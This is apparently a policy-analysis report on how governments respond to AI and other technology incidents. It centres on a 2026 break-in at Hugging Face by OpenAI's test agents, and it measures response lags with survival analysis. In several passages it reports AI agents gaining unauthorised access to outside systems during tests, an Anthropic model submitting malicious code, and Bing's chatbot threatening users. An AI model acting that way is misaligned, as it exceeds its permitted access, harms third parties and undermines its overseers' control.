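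Warner's 45 days would have been mandatory, while the June order let developers offer up to 30. That difference was smaller than the one between Hassett's comparison with new medicines and the final order, but it still proved too large.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. Johnson announced on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" the leaders of AI companies, and at the end of the month Trump and AI executives signed an accord. The Commerce Department's June directive had given companies a practical reason to cooperate. The accord resembled the commitments that seven companies gave the Biden White House in July 2023. It may have weakened the case for a statute, because opponents could now say that the government had acted.

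### The investigation and the hearing

Senators needed much less agreement to ask questions. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the break-in, with answers due by 1 October. Altman declined an invitation to testify on 30 September, and the hearing went ahead without him.

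The hearing moved the discussion from testing to liability. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied that existing law might already allow this through state negligence and product liability claims and federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law was harder to apply, since prosecutors usually have to prove human intent and no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Ohm suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. By the next day Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced their bill to make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. Of the new bills, it dealt most directly with what OpenAI's agents had done.

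Other senators worried about competition. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, warned that China might not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate freely. The split did not follow party lines, which makes it harder to predict a vote by counting each party's seats.

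Hawley could call a hearing on his own authority, but only Thune could bring a bill to the floor, and Thune was backing a different one. Hawley had been pressing leaders of both chambers for a vote on his bill with Richard Blumenthal, which would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Energy Department. They had introduced it in September 2025, ten months before the break-in. Solender reported that the two senators wrote in their letter that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do.

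### Courts and states

The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. The group asked for no damages but sought an injunction to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

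California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The state needed no new statute to sue, just as more than forty states had needed none to sue Meta over harm to children. Lawsuits are slow, and neither court had ruled against OpenAI by the time Congress returned, but these cases were the only steps after the break-in that could have ended in an order binding OpenAI specifically.

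California's new laws are weaker evidence of a response because legislators introduced them in February 2025, before the break-in. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. Newsom signed both 51 days after OpenAI's confirmation, and the break-in may have made them easier to sign. Neither law contains a kill switch, the first remedy anyone in Congress proposed.

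### Europe, Britain and China

The EU AI Act already required providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, a rule that might have applied to the break-in. The act defines serious incidents by their results, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a break-in that exposed little personal data might not qualify. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a company's model, and gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report them.

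However, the act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a closed evaluation, and a regulator could answer that the evaluation stopped being closed when the agents reached Hugging Face. If a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe took part, its claim to the exemption would be weaker still. The timing also helped OpenAI, because the Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August, about two weeks after the confirmation.

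Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July, when an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests. The institute published an investigation in October. It works with developers by agreement, so it can expose failures but cannot punish them.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. There is no good reason to credit this to the break-in, since China had been adding AI rules since 2022. The plan seems to conflict with Trump's claim in September that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. American officials were urging other G20 governments to regulate AI lightly.

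### The midterms and the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the Associated Press counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats that changed hands. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again under new committee chairs.

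The most confident forecast came the next morning, when Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. The bill would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, in which case they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. He also argued that the defeat might persuade Trump to sign such a bill.

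If Trump vetoed the legislation, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. On Hashim's figures, Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, 29 Republicans in the House. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the odds of any such legislation as steep while Trump remains in office. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, is more optimistic. He thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president, and that Democrats could put AI clauses into bills that have to pass each year.

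Hearings are easier to forecast. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, so Altman may not be able to decline in 2027 as he did in September. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, has already called for AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases of their AI tools acting in ways the designers did not intend.

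Democrats' legislative plans are more scattered. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models and a law clarifying when companies are liable for what their systems do. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, says protecting consumers from the electricity costs of data centres is a priority. Progressives such as Bernie Sanders want to curb the development of superintelligence, while the moderate Scott Peters of California has called the discussion so far "pretty devoid of fact", according to Bracy in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. A majority that agrees on regulating AI could still fail to agree on a bill, as happened with human cloning, which almost everyone opposed.

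Some members are building institutions first. On 19 November Whitesides, Moran and the Democrat Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members after serious incidents. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*), and Moran, a co-chair, is an eighth. A caucus can't pass laws or compel testimony, but it could lead to a bipartisan bill sooner after the next incident. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a more powerful body, a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*.

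The annual defence bill, which carried several of the drone measures, was a less promising route for new legislation in 2026. A Senate committee had reported its version on 15 June, five weeks before OpenAI confirmed the break-in (Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026)). The research organisation LawAI found AI provisions in the committee drafts, including some on autonomous weapons policy and military purchases of AI. Supporters of a clause on rogue agents would have had to add it as an amendment or during the final negotiations between the chambers.

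### What the break-in itself caused

The best evidence of the break-in's own effect comes from the seven weeks before Coxon resigned. In that time, members of the House proposed the kill switch bill, containment rules for the FRONTIER Act, and the Stop Rogue AI Act. On 3 September, Sabin described Washington as slow to respond. Within a week of the resignation, the Senate talks were public, Hawley had opened his investigation, and Trump was disputing the warnings on social media.

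That sequence suggests that the resignation mattered more, but two other things changed in the same weeks. Congress had been away for most of August, and OpenAI's technical report on the break-in came out only late that month. Senators therefore returned in September to a fuller account of the attack as well as new warnings about extinction. Hawley used the warnings to support his questions about Hugging Face (Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic had also disclosed three cases in which its own models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, so the break-in no longer looked like one company's mistake.

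Coxon's resignation harmed nobody and demonstrated no new ability, so it was neither an incident nor a capability demonstration. A forecaster who tracked only those two kinds of event would have missed what apparently triggered the talks. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered those talks the most likely route to a law that year.

Hawley's investigation and the two lawsuits against OpenAI would almost certainly not have happened without the break-in, and the hearing probably would not have either. The Senate talks might well have happened anyway, since little of the reported bill concerned agents. The Energy Department bill and California's audit laws were written before the break-in. The election would have changed Congress in any case. Hashim expects the election to transform AI policy but does not think that AI decided how most people voted.

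If Congress passes an AI law in the spring of 2027, popular lists will probably record it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in about nine months earlier. Measuring the lag from the resignation or from election day would be at least as reasonable, and someone who forecast the law from the break-in alone would have been right partly by luck.

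## How long do responses take, and is AI faster?

On 26 November 2026, four months after OpenAI confirmed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu still wanted Congress to pass his kill switch bill before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Nobody knows yet whether Congress will make a binding rule about the break-in, or how long that would take. Any comparison of AI with other technologies has to include such unfinished (right-censored) cases.

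### The lags in one table

Each line pairs an event with a government. "US" means the federal government, and states appear by name. An executive action here is an order, rule, guidance document or formal plan, not a speech or draft. A binding rule dates from the day people first had to obey it or, for an order to a single party, the day officials issued it. A rule counts if it addresses the cause of the alarm, even if it might have been adopted anyway. A dash means no such executive action stands out.

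| Event | Type | Government | Days to first executive action | Days to first binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House drone crash, 2015 | Incident | US | 324 | 329 |
| Caracas drone attack, 2018 | Incident | US | – | 62 |
| Gatwick closure, 2018 | Incident | UK | 56 | 84 |
| New Jersey sightings, 2024 | Incident (mostly mistaken) | US | 30 | 30 |
| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Demonstration | US | 10 | None by December 2026 |
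| Edited embryos, 2015 | Demonstration | US | 12 at most | 244 |
| He Jiankui's edited babies, 2018 | Incident | China | 1 | Within days (one team) |
| He Jiankui's edited babies, 2018 | Incident | US | – | None by December 2026 |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Incident | US | 494 | 494 (one company) |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Incident | California | – | 655 |
| Facebook breach, 2018 | Incident | US | – | None by December 2026 |
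| Molly Russell interview, 2019 | Incident | UK | 76 | 2,376 |
| Christchurch attack, 2019 | Incident | New Zealand | 3 | 3 |
| Christchurch attack, 2019 | Incident | Australia | – | 21 |
| Haugen documents, 2021 | Incident | US | – | None by December 2026 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Demonstration | South Korea | 2 | About 3,600 |
| Tay, 2016 | Incident | US | – | None by December 2026 |
| Tempe death, 2018 | Incident | Arizona | 8 | 8 (one company) |
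| Tempe death, 2018 | Incident | US | 1,199 | 1,199 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Demonstration | US | – | None by December 2026 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Demonstration | Italy | 120 | 120 (one company) |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Demonstration | China | 222 | 258 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Demonstration | US | 334 | 424 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Demonstration | EU | – | 976 |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Incident | US | – | None by December 2026 |
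| Cruise crash, 2023 | Incident | California | 22 | 22 (one company) |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Incident | US | 18 | 18 |
| Taylor Swift deepfakes, 2024 | Incident | US | – | 480 |
| Sewell Setzer lawsuit, 2024 | Incident | California | – | 436 |
| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Demonstration | Italy | 10 | 10 (one company) |
| Claude espionage campaign, 2025 | Incident | US | – | None in 145 days |
| Grok's undressing images, 2026 | Incident | Indonesia | 8 | 8 (one company) |
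| Grok's undressing images, 2026 | Incident | UK | 35 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Demonstration | US | 56 | 66 (one company) |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Both | US | 71 | None by December 2026 |

Some entries are generous. The law after the Caracas attack mainly gives powers to federal officers. The figure of 424 days for ChatGPT in the United States is right only if the Commerce Department met its 90-day deadline for requiring reports from developers. South Korea's AI law took effect almost ten years after the Go match and was hardly a response to it.

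The executive action after the Hugging Face break-in is the order that the White House unveiled on 29 September alongside the industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented them as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The line for the espionage campaign stops at day 145, when Anthropic announced Mythos, because Mythos is the likelier cause of whatever Washington did after that.

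### Why averages mislead

Nine of the 35 lines have no binding rule. Ten lines pair an AI event with the US federal government, and in five of them a binding rule followed, after 18, 66, 424, 480 and 1,199 days. The average of 437 days excludes the other five, which have no binding rule. One of those is Tay, which happened more than ten years ago.

The error is larger for recent events. The Hugging Face break-in was at most 138 days old on 5 December, so any rule that followed it by then would have had a lag of 138 days or less. A ten-year lag can appear for an event from 2016 but not for one from 2026. The average lag among completed cases therefore tends to be shorter for recent events, even if governments never speed up. Most of the AI events are more recent than the events in other fields, so this alone could make responses to AI look faster.

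Unfinished cases are common outside the United States too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision on general-purpose AI more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The European Union and Brazil accounted for more than half of the 85 binding provisions in the sample, so lags measured only where rules exist would mostly reflect those two.

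### The Kaplan–Meier estimate, worked by hand

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses each unfinished case for as long as they observed it. It estimates S(t), the share of cases that still have no response t days after the event:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every day up to t on which a response occurred

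Here d is the number of responses on that day, and n, the number at risk, is the number of cases still waiting and under observation just before that day. As *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* explains, n falls when a case gets its response or when its observation ends. While an unfinished case is under observation, it raises n and so makes each drop in S(t) smaller, though it never counts as a response.

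These are the ten US federal lines for AI, in order of time.

| Day | What happened | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Ruling on cloned voices (Biden robocall) | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 66 | Export licence requirement (Mythos) | 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 138 | Hugging Face leaves, no rule yet | | | | 0.80 |
| 145 | Espionage campaign leaves, no rule | | | | 0.80 |
| 424 | Reporting duty (ChatGPT) | 6 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
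| 480 | Take It Down Act (Taylor Swift deepfakes) | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 1,199 | Crash-reporting order (Tempe) | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1,388 | Bing leaves, no rule yet | | | | 0.40 |
| 2,851 | GPT-2 leaves, no rule yet | | | | 0.40 |
| 3,909 | Tay leaves, no rule yet | | | | 0.40 |

On day 18, one of the ten cases gets a response, so S(t) falls to 9/10, or 0.90. On day 66, one of the remaining nine gets a response, so S(t) falls to 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80. Two cases then drop out without a response, leaving six at risk on day 424, when the next response multiplies S(t) by 5/6.

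The median lag is the first day on which S(t) falls to 0.5 or below. Here it is 1,199 days, nearly three times the average for the completed cases. By this estimate, 20 percent of the events had led to a binding federal rule within one year and 47 percent within two.

The method assumes that a case that leaves early would have had the same prospects as the cases that remain. That is doubtful for the espionage campaign, which left because a bigger event displaced it, and for the break-in, which a new Congress will inherit.

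Ten cases are also too few for a precise median. If orders aimed at one company don't count, Mythos becomes an unfinished case and the median is still 1,199 days. If Biden's reporting duty doesn't count either, because the Commerce Department never made it permanent, S(t) never falls below 0.6 and there is no median. Adding two forgotten events that led to nothing, and following them for as long as Tay, would raise S(t) on day 1,199 to 0.52, again leaving no median. Such events would be easy to find, since Abraham and colleagues counted 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles alone. The true median is therefore probably longer than 1,199 days, if it exists.

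### A 2026 study of six milestones

A 2026 study attempted the same measurement across governments. Its author chose six AI milestones, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, the protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2 and advances in self-driving cars. For each, the author looked for three dates in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China: when a developer announced the capability, when officials first formally recognised it, and when the first binding rule took effect. The author treated cases without a rule by 31 December 2025, when observation ended, as right-censored.

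China was the fastest on every milestone that led to a binding rule, at 5.0 months for GPT-4 and 8.5 months for ChatGPT. The median for the European Union was between 32 and 62 months. The United States and Britain had no median because too few of their cases ended in a rule. No government had a binding rule on AI systems like AlphaFold 2. Governments usually recognised a new capability quickly but took much longer to make a rule about it.

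The results for China are weaker than they look, because the two short lags, for ChatGPT and GPT-4, both end on 15 August 2023, when China's generative AI rules took effect. GPT-4's lag is shorter only because it came out three and a half months later. The author gives China's median as 10.2 months in one place and 31 months in another, where the analysis merges some milestones. Counting one rule several times may explain much of the difference. The European figures are also inconsistent, with 62 months given as the upper bound in one passage and the lower bound in another.

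Choosing which rule counts as the response is also a matter of judgement. China released its rules on AI-generated media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out (Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*). The rules covered machine-written text and took effect on 10 January 2023, so another researcher could use that date and give China a lag of 41 days. For the European Union, the author counts the AI Act proposal of April 2021 as recognition of ChatGPT 19 months before its release. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned in August 2021 that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI (Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*).

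With only six milestones, moving one can change a median by years. The author also argues that AI is moving faster than older technologies did, since federal regulation of aviation came 23 years after the first powered flight, and the Federal Communications Commission came 58 years after the first telephone patent. But those periods run from an invention to a whole system of regulation, while the AI periods run from a product that was famous within weeks to a first rule. Nuclear power, which started under government control, took only four years.

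### The "pacing problem" and other measurements

Legal scholars have long worried that technology moves faster than governance and regulation, which the law professor Gary Marchant calls the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant warns against writing 20-year statutes for a technology that nobody yet understands, because they could be obsolete in six months. Kaal (2016) writes in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law’s Diminishing Capacity* that agencies have also become slower at making rules while innovation has sped up.

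Measurements of US rulemaking give that second claim limited support. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* finds that the median rule took 401 days from an agency's first notice to final publication, and only 1.7 percent of rules took more than ten years. The analysis leaves out delays from lawsuits, and the median covers only rules that agencies finished, since abandoned proposals have no final publication date. Even 401 days is long by the standards of AI, since a model of the same class as Mythos was on public sale after 63 days.

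Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee handled unfinished cases better. For *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), they matched almost 350 laws that gave rulemaking powers to the US Department of the Interior with the draft rules that followed. The median wait for a draft was just over a year when Congress ordered the department to write a rule, and many years when Congress only allowed it to. After four years, about 60 percent of the laws with an order had produced a draft, compared with about a quarter of the others. Hearings before a law passed and deadlines in its text were also linked to faster drafts. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, whether it says an agency "shall" or "may" write rules will be a better guide to the date of the first rule than the event that prompted the law.

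*Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes from 2013, shows how much the starting point matters. Nevada passed its law on self-driving cars in 2011, six years after the first successful desert race for them in 2005. The US Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for halting trading 35 days after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The commission already had authority over the exchanges, so it could act in weeks, as transport and data regulators later did with AI companies.

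In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists on European AI policy, most respondents thought AI would outpace regulators over the next decade, though they considered this very undesirable. One respondent called the claim that regulation lags "an old argument and not universally true". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legal responses to new technology are often panicked and go too far, so a fast response isn't necessarily a success. The short-lived export controls on Anthropic's models partly support that view.

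### AI beside the other technologies

The fairest comparison is between responses at the same stage. The table lists lags in days, including some that the first table leaves out because another response came earlier.

| Response stage | Drones | Cloning and gene editing | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing in Congress | 22 | 11, 59 | 22, 24 | 34, 72, about 120, 167 |
| Binding order to one party | None | Within days | 494 | 8, 8, 10, 22, 66, 120 |
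| Newly written binding rule | 62, 84, 329, 395 | 244, 827 | 21, 655, 2,376 | 258, 424, 436, 480, 976, 1,199, about 3,600 |
| Lines with no binding rule | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 20 |

AI's speed advantage is clearest in orders to a single company. Officials used permits, privacy law and internet blocking to act against Uber, Cruise, DeepSeek and xAI within about three weeks. Social media companies didn't face comparable orders so quickly, perhaps because they had no permits for officials to suspend. But regulators in other fields have acted about as fast when they had the power, as with the 30-day flight ban in New Jersey.

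Congress has been slower to hold hearings on AI than on the other technologies. Three of the four AI hearings came after a longer delay than any of the non-AI hearings, partly because GPT-2 and ChatGPT had no victims and the Hugging Face hearing had to wait for the end of the August recess.

Governments have not been faster to write new rules for AI either. The shortest lag for AI, China's 258 days, is longer than the lags for the Australian law on violent videos, the first American counter-drone law, the British no-fly zone and the American rider on edited embryos. Among broad laws, the EU's duties on general-purpose models came 976 days after ChatGPT, while Britain's duties to protect children online came 2,376 days after the Molly Russell interview, but the EU's AI Act was under way before ChatGPT. The AI Act also took 38 months from proposal to adoption, against 22 for the EU's Digital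 Services Act.

The US executive branch seems to have become faster at responding to AI events. Biden's order came 334 days after ChatGPT, and Trump's orders came 56 days after Mythos and 71 days after the break-in. But such a trend can depend on which event the lag is measured from. The Italian data regulator's lag fell from 120 days for ChatGPT to 10 for DeepSeek, but the improvement disappears if the first lag is measured from the ChatGPT data leak instead of the launch.

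The comparison depends a lot on which events are included. The table has nine rows that pair the US federal government with an event outside AI. In four of them (44 percent), a binding rule followed within a year, and the median lag is 494 days. AI looks much slower, at 20 percent and 1,199 days. But without the three drone events, only one of the remaining six (17 percent) led to a binding rule within a year, and AI looks about average.

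## Why do some events produce law and others only hearings?

Governments responded differently to each of nuclear power's three famous accidents since 1979, although the industry and its international agency stayed much the same. Comparing these accidents is a better way to study why governments respond differently than comparing AI events, most of which are recent and many of which are unfinished.

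### Three accidents and a hole in the ozone layer

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died in the accident, but about 140,000 people left the area. The Option Space, a publication on AI and geopolitics, describes a strong response at home. President Carter set up a commission of inquiry, the nuclear regulator tightened its requirements on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded its own inspection body that December. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but they saw the accident as an American failure that Americans could fix. No treaty followed, though in 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering safety inspections to countries that asked for them.

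A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radiation across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had acknowledged the accident. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two conventions. One requires a country to warn others of an accident that may affect them, and the other organises international help after an accident. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects by 1985. Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors or penalties for countries that break it. Countries did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

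The March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan got the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl. Six months later, IAEA members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed strengthening the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 other countries would accept only a non-binding declaration.

The ozone treaty followed a scientific discovery rather than an accident. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and 853 days later countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs.

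The Option Space draws five conditions from these and other cases. The table applies them to the four cases above and to COVID-19.

| Case | Institution in place | Clear attribution | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Ready solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only for the US | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding limits in 28 months |
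| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in 5 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Non-binding plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed origin | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty text after 5 years, without the US |

Every case had an institution in place, so the table can't show whether having one matters. *The Option Space* reasonably argues that having one mattered after Chernobyl, because the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA and might have stayed away from a conference that Western governments had called, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the agency.

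Clear attribution seems to matter less than one might expect. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol weeks before scientists published the measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. Having a solution ready wasn't enough after Fukushima, when Switzerland had a proposed treaty amendment but lacked the votes to pass it.

Harm across borders and aligned politics fit the results best. Both conditions were present for the two binding agreements that came within three years, and neither was present for Three Mile Island or Fukushima. However, aligned politics shares a weakness with Kingdon's policy window: it is easiest to identify afterwards. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. The Option Space describes its list as a rough map and says that the conditions overlap.

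The Hugging Face break-in was unusually easy to attribute, since OpenAI confirmed what its agents had done. But the harm fell mainly on one company, and AI has no body with the IAEA's expertise and standing. Given these conditions, a forecaster would have expected no treaty, and there was none by early December 2026.

### Who can act and who can block

Three Mile Island changed American rules without a treaty, and the American regulator already had the power to write those rules. The 35 pairs of events and governments in the earlier table of lags can be sorted to see how much existing authority matters elsewhere. A binding rule followed in 26 of them.

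| How officials made the first binding rule | Cases | Median lag | Cases within 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing authority | 17 | 35 days | 11 |
| New statute | 9 | 480 days | 2 |

China's 2023 measures and Britain's delayed deepfake offence count as existing authority here, because officials could put both into force without a new legislative vote. The table leaves out the nine pairs with no binding rule, so both medians are too short. Existing authority also tends to produce narrower rules. Eight of the 17 applied to a single company or research team, and several did not last, including the first drone register and the export controls on Anthropic.

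Officials may have a power and not use it. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 over a gap in their safeguards, but issued no such directive to OpenAI after an actual break-in five weeks later. Lawfare, a legal publication, relays its editor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that export controls already work as a kill switch for frontier models, with serious due-process problems. If he is right, Washington had the legal power to restrict OpenAI too. It may have imposed nothing because the agents involved were experimental, so there was no product to withdraw.

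Whether an event produces a statute depends partly on how many people can block the bill. New Zealand, whose parliament has one chamber, banned most semi-automatic weapons within four weeks of the Christchurch attack. Four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, 54 of 100 US senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the measure failed because it needed 60. A bill can still be slow when few people can block it, as British governments with a majority took more than four years to pass the Online Safety Act.

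Elections can speed up a law or stop it, depending on who controls the agenda. Australia's government passed its 2019 law on violent videos on the last sitting day before an election. After Fukushima, German chancellor Angela Merkel suspended her government's extension of reactor lifetimes within three days, with an important state election 13 days away. That summer parliament voted to close all the country's reactors by 2022, returning to a policy an earlier government had enacted in 2002. In the United States in 2026, leaders who did not want an AI safety law could let the Senate talks stall and wait for the recess. An approaching election seems to help when the government wants to act and needs no one else's consent.

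Organised opposition is harder to measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies cast doubt on the science, then argued that it was too uncertain to justify action. The paper gives three quotations from the debates on tobacco, climate and AI and asks readers to guess which is which. It also notes that companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023.

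Casper and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone who asks for evidence is trying to delay. Some independent researchers doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. In response, the paper proposes starting with rules that make companies document and disclose risks, which would produce the evidence that both sides want.

The cases suggest that industry opposition can weaken a measure, but that industry support is not enough to pass one. The chemical industry resisted CFC limits for about ten years, and the treaty came after DuPont, the largest producer, had changed sides. Trump shortened the period of early access to new models after technology executives complained. But the Senate talks still failed after OpenAI called for legislation in September 2026.

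### When an event speeds up a race

A response can also push a technology forward. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which was purely a capability demonstration. Senate hearings began 52 days later. President Eisenhower's administration created ARPA, a defence research agency, 126 days after the launch. Within a year, a Congress controlled by the other party had passed two laws in response. Eisenhower signed the one founding NASA on day 298 and the one funding science, mathematics and language teaching on day 333.

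None of these measures restricted rockets. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit opened for signature in January 1967, more than nine years after the launch. Congress probably moved so quickly because the bills handed out money, which benefited many members and gave no industry a reason to oppose them.

Sputnik resembles AlphaGo's victories, after which South Korea and China announced funding and ambitious targets. In all three cases, a foreign achievement embarrassed a government that wanted to catch up. Dolly the sheep and ChatGPT came from Western laboratories, and several Western governments responded by restricting the technology. DeepSeek's R1 also fits the pattern, because Western governments restricted the Chinese product but not their own developers. These cases are few, but a forecaster should ask who achieved a new capability before asking how alarming it is.

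Trump has opposed a slowdown because of China, even though Mythos was an American achievement. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults think it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half say that about competing with China.

### Attention and the number of rules

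An event can reach lawmakers through news coverage, public interest, or both. The researcher who timed the responses to six AI milestones also combined a database of worldwide news coverage, Google search data and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Governments averaged 0.15 AI regulatory events a month before ChatGPT and 1.00 afterwards. The increase coincided with the largest spike in searches about AI and the most favourable sustained news coverage in the data, which does not fit the idea that regulators respond mainly to frightening stories.

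Public interest seemed to lead press coverage. Search interest predicted more favourable coverage (p = 0.006; a pattern this strong would rarely appear by chance), but coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905). Once the analysis included searches, the amount of news coverage did not help predict regulatory activity.

None of this shows that attention causes rules. The researcher's tests could not establish whether public interest drives regulation or whether interest, rules and the technology all rose together. The averages imply only about 14 events in the eight years before ChatGPT and 37 in the three years after, and anything else that changed around the end of 2022 could also explain the increase. Some of the later activity came from work that governments had begun earlier, such as the EU AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. The list also includes regulatory events of any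 kind, so the total could rise without an increase in binding rules.

Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive, told a conference in June 2026 that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He pointed to timing, public pressure, media reaction and the combined effect of several shocks (Bracy 2026, *AI risks are here*).

### What events do to public opinion

Surveys suggest that recent AI events changed how much Americans care about the issue more than whether they want rules. The best before-and-after evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports polls of mostly the same people before and after the Mythos announcement. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65 percent in February and March and 68 percent in June and July. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from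 -2 to +7 points, so there may have been no change. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78 to 76 percent.

Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas did rise sharply, from 49 to 61 percent. Mythos had little to do with data centres, so local disputes over power and water are a likelier cause.

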